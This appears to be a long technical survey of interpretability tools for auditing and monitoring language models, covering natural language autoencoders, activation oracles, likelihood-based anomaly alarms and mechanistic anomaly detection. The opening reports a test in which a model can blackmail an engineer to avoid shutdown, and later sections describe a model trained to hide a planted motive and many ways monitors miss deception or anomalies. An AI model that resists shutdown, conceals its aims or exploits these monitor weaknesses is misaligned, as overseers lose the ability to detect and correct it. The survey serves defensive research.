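The model may suspect that it is being tested even when the measured rate is low. On a test in which the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test. The 50 tokens mostly fell outside the relevant sentences, which made up a small part of long replies. Even at tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion, the descriptions did not mention suspicion. Anthropic planned to include this measurement in later pre-release audits.

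### Finding a motive that researchers planted

A fairer test of an auditing tool uses a model whose secret the researchers know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier research. Its training data included documents about a made-up Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by the reward models that AI companies use to score answers, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it passed if it discovered that the odd behaviours came from what the model had learned about flaws in reward models.

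In the main comparison, the auditor had no access to the model's training data, and the researchers trained both the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on generic text. According to Anthropic, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

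NLAs also helped when the auditor could search all the training data. When it could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fake study, searching alone worked well and NLAs added nothing. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. Their descriptions also varied by layer. Those from an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through included individual biases but not the idea behind them.

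The successful descriptions may also have drawn on the verbaliser's own weights rather than the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. An activation about chocolate could have prompted it to recall the study, even if the activation contained no information about reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as drawing out knowledge that the audited model had. Whether that knowledge came from the activation or the verbaliser's weights matters little to an auditor who wants the root cause, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe.

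### False details

NLA descriptions contain many claims that a reader can disprove by checking the text. In the couplet example, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. To study these confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description and compare them with the text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about details. For example, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a royal chronicle from the right dynasty that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions at several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read for recurring themes and treat single details with suspicion.

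The researchers had reason to expect training to reduce false claims, because deleting a true claim from a description raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one did. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. Its proposed replacement, Flow-NLA, limited this increase and kept substantial gains in how well the descriptions predict behaviour.

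A small calculation shows how training can favour false details even though true ones help more. Suppose that an activation has a component of size 1 in the direction for one particular king. The verbaliser can tell that the text is about a dynasty but reads the king poorly, and the name it writes is right 30% of the time. The reconstructor learns by regression, so it puts only 0.3 in the direction of whichever king the text names. If the name is right, the squared error in that direction falls from 1 to 0.49. If it is wrong, the error rises from 0 to 0.09. On average, naming a king saves

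0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09,

compared with naming nobody. So reconstruction rewards the verbaliser for guessing, although 70% of its guesses are false. The example also gives the pattern in the deletion test, since removing a correct name costs much more than removing a wrong one.

Some claims that are false about the text may be partly true of the activation. For example, a model processing a text about a dynasty's records might well represent the royal chronicle, even if the text never names it. A verbaliser's claim that the text mentions the chronicle would then be false, although the activation does have something to do with the chronicle. Comparing the description with the text can't distinguish this case from pure invention.

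The descriptions could also mislead if the two networks had developed a private code, in which ordinary words carried hidden information for the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow with training. They still expect that enough training could produce such a code. Writing quality also declined steadily during training, so a longer run may improve FVE but make the descriptions harder to read.

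### Which activation, or which account of it?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates two requirements for a good description. It should make clear which activation it belongs to, and it should let a reader tell a true account of that activation from a false one. Denamganaï tested both on one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, using activations from real chatbot conversations. In each test, the reconstructor turned the candidate descriptions into vectors, and the candidate whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the real activation was selected.

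The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model write versions of the description that changed a single claim, for example from trademark law to copyright law, and kept nearly every other word the same. The original beat these versions only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for versions with two or four false claims.

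The angles between the vectors show why. The reconstruction typically misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new error is roughly √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. The average increases for different changes were:

| Change to the description | Increase in error (degrees) |
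|---|---|
| Swap one word mechanically | 0.05 |
| Make one claim false | 0.06 |
| Reword lightly, keeping every claim true | 1.78 |
| Use the description of another activation | 23.86 |

A true description in different words therefore harms the reconstruction more than a false description in nearly the same words. This is roughly what we would expect from the training objective, which compares each reconstruction with one target activation and doesn't test whether a rival description of the same activation would do worse. Training strongly rewards getting the general subject right because that moves the vector a lot, but it hardly rewards distinguishing trademark from copyright, which moves the vector very little.

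With 35 conversations, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with both guessing and a moderately useful signal. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 250 conversations. Six kinds of mechanical word swap all scored between 48% and 51%, which is some reason to think the signal is real but weak. But the experiment used one NLA, one layer and one token position in each conversation, and larger samples from the same NLA would not show whether other NLAs behave the same way.

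The test also assumes that the original description is true. If 30% of the claims changed in the rival descriptions were already false, and the judge could only guess in those cases, its success rate on the true claims would be about 65% instead of 60%. But the judge had advantages over any human monitor, because it had been trained together with the verbaliser and could compare each candidate with the real activation. Denamganaï tested only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, so his results provide no direct evidence about claims concerning plans or intentions.

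He also looked for a private code, and found that rewording by an outside model usually caused little loss. The median loss was 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. Shuffling the words caused a loss of 15.2%, so the reconstructor uses word order, as a reader of English would. However, 5% of the rewordings lost more than a quarter of that distance, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the others. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from the verbaliser's training partner with scores from an independent reconstructor, and judges faithfulness one claim at a time.

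### Claims about what an activation does

Auditors mostly want to know more than what a text is about. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and reflects the model's decision to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the reconstruction unchanged, and replacing it with a false account of the activation's purpose would worsen the reconstruction only as much as the new wording shifted the vector. They conclude that reconstruction shows that a description is sufficient to identify an activation, but not that it is faithful to what the activation does.

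Their objection is strongest for claims about purpose, because the purpose of an activation depends on what later layers do with it. Suppose two models have identical layers up to the one that the NLA reads and different layers after it. Their activations at that layer would be the same, and so would the NLA's descriptions and FVE, even if one model used information in the activation to soften bad news and the other ignored that information. A score that compares only an activation with its reconstruction therefore can't distinguish the two models. The deletion experiments didn't test claims about purpose, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed only claims about the input text.

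Auditors can check a description using interventions and training data, as in the audits of Opus 4.6. But Šekrst and Geld point out that this is easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden aims, which auditors most want to find. This is a good reason not to trust a description on its own. It is a weaker objection to using descriptions as leads, because a lead can be worth following even if most leads are false, as long as the auditor can test it.

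### Confabulation and posterior collapse

An invented detail resembles a collapsed latent, which has the same distribution for every input and so carries no information. Suppose the verbaliser always includes a king's name but picks it at random, regardless of the activation. The name is then a collapsed part of the description. The reconstructor would learn to ignore it, just as a decoder ignores a collapsed latent, so nothing in training would push the verbaliser to correct it. The main difference is that a reader may believe the name because it appears in a fluent sentence, whereas a collapsed numerical latent is obviously noise.

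Most real confabulations carry some information about the activation, even though they are false. The royal chronicle, for example, was false but belonged to the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. Denamganaï's rival descriptions each contained a false claim, but could still be matched to their own activation among 40 candidates 95% of the time. Many false statements would therefore pass the usual tests for collapse, which check whether a latent carries information.

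The KL penalty also works differently. A divergence of zero means that the latent has collapsed in a variational autoencoder, but in an NLA it means only that the verbaliser writes as it did after the warm start, when its descriptions already supported an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A researcher looking for collapsed details would have to check whether each kind of detail varies with the activation, and then check separately whether it is true.

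### Asking questions instead

An activation oracle is a supervised alternative, a language model that receives activations and a question about them, such as what language the text is in. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on tasks with known answers, which were yes-or-no classification, predicting the tokens before or after an activation, and answering questions about a system prompt. The same oracle can take one activation, a sequence of them or the difference between two.

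Researchers can ask an oracle about a specific property, but the question also suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker could guess yes, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian has had no such hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording the question changed scores by up to 10%, and that some oracles gave confident, invented answers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles also made things up when pushed to be specific, and that their answers were often too vague to be wrong. Many of their apparent successes could have come from recovering the nearby text and paraphrasing it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* modestly reduced vagueness and invention by changing the training data, partly so that an oracle couldn't answer just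 by recovering the text.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared the two approaches on a task with known answers. Given a model and a fine-tuned version of it, they subtracted one model's activation from the other's on the same prompt and had an NLA describe the difference. This only works if the verbaliser can interpret sums and differences of activations, so they first tested this with word analogies. They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man" and checked whether the description contained "queen". Across thousands of analogies and four open models, the description named the right word 80% to 87% of the time when they used the activation at the word itself, and almost never named the subtracted word.

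They then used 20 versions of each of the four models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret word. The descriptions revealed the secret for most of them, often from tokens before the user's message. This is better evidence than the Oxford case that the information came from the activations, because the verbaliser was a copy of the original model and had never learned which word was secret. Some successes were false. For instance, the verbaliser wrote "book" for nearly every model, so finding the secret word "book" was weak evidence that the method had worked.

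An NLA also doesn't work on every fine-tuned version of its model. Reconstruction remained good after light fine-tuning on three of the four models, but FVE on Llama-3.3-70B fell by an average of 0.31 for prompts about the secret. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable after the model was heavily retrained on code.

On a harder task, an automatic judge graded from 1 to 5 how well each method identified the purpose of three harmful fine-tunes. NLAs averaged 2.67 and activation oracles 3.18. The Activation Difference Lens, which needs no training, averaged 3.55, and an agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The NLA descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of the text and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, so the judge tended to miss it. This pattern probably comes from the warm start.

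Blasi Núñez and colleagues also continued the reinforcement learning on activation differences, adding a bonus whenever a description contained the right word. On secret words that the NLA had not seen in this training, the share of descriptions that contained the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, while mentions of other models' secrets mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and secrets that the NLA had almost never found before the extra training remained hidden.

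## Does a low likelihood show that something is unusual?

To catch dangers that nobody has thought to label, a designer can fit a generative model to activations from ordinary use and flag any new activation to which the model assigns a low likelihood. Christopher Bishop proposed this idea in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), who cite his work in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, expected it to work well with modern generative models.

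Such an alarm can use the log-likelihood, or the ELBO in its place. It can also use the reconstruction error, on the assumption that a model reconstructs inputs poorly when they are unlike its training data, or a distance in latent space, such as how far the encoder's output is from the centre of the prior. Most research on how these scores fail concerns the likelihood and uses images.

### The house numbers

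Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers, and repeated the test with images of clothing and handwritten digits. A normalising flow uses a reversible function to map each image to a latent vector of the same size, so it can compute the image's likelihood exactly. The scores below are in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a more probable image.

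| Training set | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

Each image in the first row has 3,072 pixel values, so the model gave an average house number a log-likelihood about 2,300 nats higher than a new photograph of the kind it had trained on. An alarm for low likelihood would have missed nearly all the house numbers. The same thing happened with a variational autoencoder and a model that predicts images pixel by pixel. Averaging five separately trained flows didn't help, and neither would stopping the training early. However, a flow trained on house numbers gave photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

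### Density and volume

The likelihood of a continuous vector is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and in high dimensions nearly all the volume is far from the centre. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent entries, each with a standard normal distribution, and the density model is exactly right. The log density at a point is a constant minus half the squared distance from the origin. A typical sample has a squared distance of about 4,096, so its log density is about 2,048 nats lower than the origin's. Yet samples almost always lie close to radius 64, and the chance of one landing within 32 of the origin is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. Moving from radius 64 to radius 32 raises the log density by 1,536 nats, but a thin shell of the same thickness has 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ times less volume at radius 32, which lowers the log probability of landing in it by 2,838 nats.

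Suppose the studied model enters an unusual state in which every entry of its activation vector has half its usual standard deviation. Its activations then lie near radius 32, and each has a log-likelihood about 1,536 nats higher than an ordinary activation's. An alarm that flags low likelihoods would not flag them.

The house numbers (SVHN) are a milder version of this. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their pixel values had nearly the same average as those of the photographs (CIFAR-10) but varied less in all three colour channels, so that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Making the images in either set greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood.

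Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account. Write P for the distribution of ordinary data, Q for the distribution of unusual data and M for the model. The average log-likelihood of ordinary data minus that of unusual data is

KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is the entropy, or spread, of a distribution. The alarm works on average when this difference is positive. The first term is what a designer wants to measure, since it grows as the unusual data become less like the model. In the example it is 1,303 nats, and the second term is zero because the model is perfect. But the unusual data have 2,839 nats less entropy, so the total is −1,536. Simple data can be very unlike the training data and still get a higher likelihood.

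Researchers disagree about how much of the original result this explains. If house numbers could never occur among the photographs, a perfect model would give them a density of zero, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the cause. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even slight noise in the pixels makes every image possible in principle, so nobody should assume that the two sets are completely separate. The problem in the normal distribution example occurs even when the model fits perfectly, so a better model would not by itself make the alarm reliable.

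### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's main objection applies even in one dimension. Suppose a quantity y has a standard normal distribution. Its density is 0.40 at y = 0 and 0.24 at y = −1, so y = −1 looks less ordinary. If we record the same quantity as x = eʸ, the two points become x = 1 and x = 0.37, with densities 0.40 and 0.66. The new scale squeezes small values together, which reverses the order even though the data contain the same information.

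They prove that an adversarial choice of coordinates can do much worse. One choice makes the density the same everywhere. In two or more dimensions, another swaps the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They also construct an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black and about one in 1,000 is white. A perfect density model gives the white pixels no lower a density than the black ones, because the black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as much of colour space. It flags only pixels of a dark grey that is hard to notice.

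Activations have somewhat less arbitrary coordinates than images. Later layers begin by multiplying an activation by matrices, and a reversible linear change of coordinates multiplies every density by the same constant, so it can't change how activations rank by density. The change from one layer to another is nonlinear and can reverse a ranking, so an engineer with perfect density models of two layers could get opposite rankings of the same two texts, even if neither layer had lost any information.

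### Repairs

If ordinary samples have a characteristic likelihood, a monitor can flag samples whose likelihood is either too high or too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes this typicality test. In the example with the normal distribution, an ordinary activation's log-likelihood has a standard deviation of about 45 nats, so the test easily catches the strange state, whose log-likelihood is 1,536 nats above average.

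On real images, the typicality test needed several examples at once to work well. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten. A related test based on distance in latent space flagged only 19% of batches of ten. A monitor could similarly pool the tokens in a conversation, but the typicality test assumes that examples are independent, and neighbouring tokens are not.

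The typicality test also misses unusual inputs whose likelihoods match those of typical ones, however many inputs are pooled. Nalisnick and colleagues report that a flow trained on faces gave faces and CIFAR-10 photographs almost identical likelihoods, so the test could not separate them. In the normal example, an activation with one entry equal to 64 and all others zero has exactly the same probability density as a typical sample, although the chance of an entry that large is negligible and any check of individual entries would flag it.

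Another fix is to subtract the log-likelihood under a second, reference model. Simple inputs tend to be probable under both models, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the incoming data cancels on average. Le Lan and Dinh add that a ratio of densities does not depend on the coordinates, since recoding the data multiplies both densities by the same factor. But the designer has to choose the reference model, and so has to guess what anomalies look like. Researchers have used a model of randomly perturbed training images, a model of millions of unrelated images, and an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. The compressor corrects for complexity, because a simple image compresses to a small file. The choice is less obvious for activations, though a reference fitted to a wide range of text might suit a monitor whose main model is fitted to one service's traffic.

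Perturbed images can be poor stand-ins for anomalies. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods trained on them fail on certain datasets. The paper proposes a likelihood ratio that uses a single model and needs no such stand-ins.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe a method by Xiao and colleagues for variational autoencoders. It compares the likelihood score from the trained encoder with the score after optimising the posterior for that one input. The method detects unfamiliar inputs by using the encoder's error on them, which is a nuisance in other settings. It would miss an unfamiliar input on which the encoder happened to work well.

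In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested several fixes on ten pairs of image sets, using the same type of flow throughout. Five of the pairs are below, with the ordinary set first and AUROC as the score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | Faces, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Faces, CIFAR-10 | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
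| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means that the alarm is almost always wrong, so reversing it would work very well on that pair. But reversing it would make the alarm fail for digits and clothing, and a monitor's operator doesn't know in advance which case will arise. The older repairs have the same weakness, since each helps with the well-known failure but does worse than guessing on at least one other pair.

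Kim and Yoon's method raises the entropy of suspicious images by adding random noise before computing the likelihood. To decide how much noise to add, it extracts the image's features with a separate pretrained image classifier and compares them with stored features of the training images. The less similar the closest match, the more noise it adds. Noise lowers the likelihood, so unfamiliar images get low scores.

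The results are excellent, but the last row suggests that they are mostly due to the similarity measure. Used without any likelihood, it did as well as the full method or better on nine of the ten pairs. The method even worked when Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, so that the likelihood could depend only on how much noise there was. They don't claim to beat similarity alone in general, and they ran another test with an artificially poor similarity measure to show that the likelihood can contribute. There the similarity measure scored about 0.76 and the full method 0.78 to 0.82. But the ordinary images in that test were house numbers, and the plain likelihood already scored above 0.99 on the same pairs, so adding noise had made detection much worse. For a studied model, a sensible baseline for any likelihood alarm would be the distance to the nearest activation in a stored set of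 ordinary ones.

A score for the whole input can also hide a local anomaly, a problem that *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses. In the normal distribution example, ten entries that are each three standard deviations from their mean lower the log-likelihood by about 40 nats, which is less than its ordinary variation of 45 nats.

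Their models learn by flow matching, like the diffusion model of activations described earlier, so they can provide an actual log-likelihood. The program follows the flow from the data point back to noise, takes the log density of that noise, and corrects for how much the flow stretched or squeezed volume along the way. Cao and colleagues compute this correction only for chosen entries, while the rest of the input still influences the flow as context. They found that likelihood was still unreliable for speech, so they built scores from the flow's velocities instead, and they report that these scores detect mispronounced sounds better than likelihood-based ones. In speech, the position of each sound determines which entries to score. A monitor would need a comparable way to choose which part of an activation to examine, perhaps a subspace that earlier inspection had linked to a topic of concern.

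### Do activations behave like images?

The paradox is rare in tables of ordinary measurements. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on 47 such datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.86, and scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, where eight of the other detectors did too. However, the researchers chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, and a monitor for unknown dangers can't be tuned this way.

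One of their explanations is that most of these tables have fewer than 100 columns. The effect of a small difference in spread grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the usual variation in log-likelihood grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose the unusual data have a standard deviation 5% smaller than the ordinary data. With ten entries, their average log-likelihood is 0.5 nats higher than that of the ordinary data, compared with a usual variation of 2.2 nats. With 4,096 entries, it is 200 nats higher, compared with a usual variation of 45. Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing images to fewer components. With CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs, as the ordinary data, cutting the number of components from 1,024 to 30 raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.08 to 0.35, a large improvement but still worse than guessing.

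Kim and colleagues' other explanation is that neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. They cite a 2021 estimate by Pope and colleagues that the number of independent ways, called the intrinsic dimension, is 11 for CIFAR-10, or 0.4% of the number of values in each image. For four of the tables, Kim and colleagues estimate that the intrinsic dimension is between 39% and 81% of the number of columns.

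The activations of a model like Llama 8B resemble images in their number of entries. They may also be strongly correlated, as in the genomic model Evo1, where a few directions hold nearly all the variance. But unlike pixels, activations contain processed information about meaning, which may matter more. Kim and colleagues ran their flow on ten sets of embeddings, vectors that other neural networks had computed from images or text. It beat all the other deep methods on nine of them, with no clear case of the paradox. Low correlation doesn't seem enough to explain this result, because the intrinsic dimension of the CIFAR-10 embeddings was only 23 out of 512, or 4.5%, which is closer to images than to tables. The flow's success was also only relative to the other methods, since its AUROC on the five text datasets ranged from about 0.50 to 0.76, which is too low for an alarm on live traffic.

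Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) report more encouraging evidence in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*. They fitted a generative model to the internal features of image classifiers and found that the classifiers' errors tended to occur where the features had low probability. Together with the embedding results, this suggests that a monitor that flags low-likelihood activations is more likely to detect unusual ones poorly than to consistently give them higher likelihoods than ordinary ones. A designer should still check whether known test cases get suspiciously high likelihoods.

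### When reconstruction works too well

An alarm on reconstruction error avoids the problem of volume, but it works only if the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar kinds of data poorly. The training objective doesn't require this. An autoencoder that learned to copy any input would have a perfect training loss, but it would never set off the alarm.

A sparse autoencoder can fail this way without simply copying its input. Consider the earlier dictionary of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with at most two latents active. Suppose the first and second directions never occur together in ordinary use. If the studied model then combines them, the best code reconstructs the activation with zero error. The usual one-pass encoder would leave some error in this example, but that error comes from a flaw in the encoder, and a better encoder would raise no alarm. A larger dictionary can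 also prevent alarms, because it can reconstruct more activations that never occur in ordinary use.

The new combination would get a low likelihood if the prior reflected that the two latents never occur together, but priors that treat latents as independent do not reflect this. A designer could fit a second density model to the latents, though it would have all the problems of likelihood described above.

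The number of latents and the penalty on them therefore determine what the alarm can detect, and we can't choose the best settings from ordinary data alone. Nalisnick and colleagues cite 2018 work by Škvára and colleagues, who found that the reconstruction likelihood of a variational autoencoder worked well as an alarm only when they could tune the settings on known anomalies.

### Strange, dangerous, both or neither

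Even a perfect test for unusual cases would need a definition of "unusual". Le Lan and Dinh point out that 95% of a distribution can be labeled typical in infinitely many ways. For a normal distribution, the other 5% could be both tails, one tail or a narrow band around the mean. They also cite a proof that no test can beat guessing when the distribution of unusual cases is unspecified. A designer who picks a score therefore assumes something about what dangerous cases will look like.

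Most strange inputs are harmless. A rare dialect or a damaged file may produce activations unlike any in the monitor's training data. Suppose that ten of a million conversations are harmful, and that harmful conversations are ten times as likely as others to be among the strangest 1%. An alarm that flags the strangest 1% will flag about 10,000 conversations, including about one of the ten harmful ones.

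Dangerous behaviour can also be ordinary. If the studied model sometimes misled its users while engineers were collecting activations, the density model was fitted to activations from that deception as part of normal behaviour. Fitting the density model more accurately would then make the deception look less unusual.

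## How well do monitors built on internal representations perform in tests?

The obvious alternatives to a monitor built on latents are a probe trained on the raw activations and a monitor, usually another language model, that reads the output text. Neither requires fitting a latent variable model, so fitting one is worthwhile only if the latent-based monitor catches more harmful cases than either alternative, at a false-alarm rate that human reviewers can handle.

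A monitor's false-alarm rate has to be very low when harm is rare. For example, a monitor might detect 90% of harmful conversations and flag 1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%.

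Most tests report AUROC, which doesn't show how a monitor performs at such low rates. If the scores of harmful and harmless cases are normally distributed with the same spread, AUROC translates as follows:

| AUROC | Harmful cases caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 9% |
| 0.85 | 19% |
| 0.94 | 45% |
| 0.995 | 91% |

A second monitor can help by checking only the conversations that the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so 45% of the remaining alarms are real. If it makes the same mistakes as the first monitor, it removes no false alarms.

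### Anomalies without labels

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produced for an unusual internal reason, even if no one understands that reason. An engineer collects trusted examples, on which the model behaves normally, and fits a detector to the model's internals on them. The detector then flags new inputs for which the model's internals look different. Unlike an ordinary probe, it needs no examples of the problem.

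In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors at EleutherAI, an AI research group. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. The faulty rule for addition, for example, was to add one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 became 36. Other tasks covered subjects such as city populations, science and text sentiment.

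The trusted examples were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. A good detector should ignore the harmless change in difficulty but react to the change in the model's reasoning.

An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging every prompt without "Alice" in it. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, one standard detector improved only on modular addition and often did much worse on the other tasks.

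Johnston and colleagues trained two latent variable models, a TopK sparse autoencoder and a normalizing flow, on the original Llama, before its fine-tuning. Some detectors used these models. Others used the activations directly, or estimates of how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) affected the answer.

They also varied the scoring rule. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the trusted average, with less weight on directions in which trusted examples vary a lot. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are. For the sparse autoencoder, one score simply counted the active latents that had never been active on a trusted example. (A dead latent can't contribute to this count.) The average AUROCs on Llama were:

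| Source | Scoring rule | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new latents | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 0.729 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Probability density | 0.581 |
| Effects of attention heads | Local outlier factor | 0.730 |

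The latent variable models therefore gave no improvement over the raw activations. Under the normal assumption above, even the best of these detectors would catch only about 9% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The flow's two scores differed most on arithmetic. On addition, Mahalanobis distance between the flow's latents had an average AUROC of 0.994 across layers, while the flow's density had 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. The likelihood paradox may be part of the reason. The comparison also favours Mahalanobis distance because it measures how unusual an activation is relative to the trusted examples, while the density measures how unusual it is for the original Llama.

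Detectors generally did better on Mistral. The best one fitted only to trusted examples estimated how easily changes inside the network could cause errors in a probe for the model's answers, and its average AUROC was 0.852. The worst measured how much rephrasing a question changed the answer, and its AUROC of 0.506 was about the same as guessing. A method called quantum entropy had the highest average in the study, 0.936, but it also used the unlabelled test examples to find directions in which they varied more than the trusted ones. Bob-like examples were common in that test set. If only one example in 10,000 were anomalous, the anomalies would hardly affect the variance, and the method would probably lose much of this advantage.

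No detector worked across all the models and tasks. On Llama, the best detector for each arithmetic task had an AUROC of 1.000, but the best for city populations reached only 0.581 and the best for sentiment 0.741. Llama had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on the population and sentiment tasks, so there was a difference to detect. Anomalies were usually easier to detect when the names changed the model's behaviour more, though sentiment was an exception.

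A harmless change in the data can mislead a detector, as the science questions show. By accident, over 99% of the correct answers in the easy set were "true" and over 99% in the hard set were "false". A detector fitted to the easy set could therefore flag nearly every hard question as unusual, whichever name it contained. The average AUROC for this task on Mistral was 0.524.

Using several detectors may not help much, because they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.99 with that of the sparse autoencoder's count of new latents. The correlation was only 0.60 for a detector based on attention heads, but simply combining that kind of detector with activations didn't improve performance.

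More encouragingly for internal monitors, the detectors did about as well on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules gave the same answer as on questions where the answers differed. For the local outlier factor on Llama's activations, the AUROCs were 0.763 and 0.768, respectively. When the rules agree, the answer alone gives no evidence of which rule the model used. However, the name is visible in the prompt, and some of the detectors may have been responding to it rather than to the faulty rule.

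### Perturbing the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that uses a model's losses instead of its activations. The detector makes small random changes to the studied model's weights, typically 1,000 times for a language model, while keeping it close to the original. After each change, it measures the loss, which is higher when the changed model assigns a lower probability to the original model's output. If two outputs rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags an output whose loss has a low average correlation with the losses on trusted examples.

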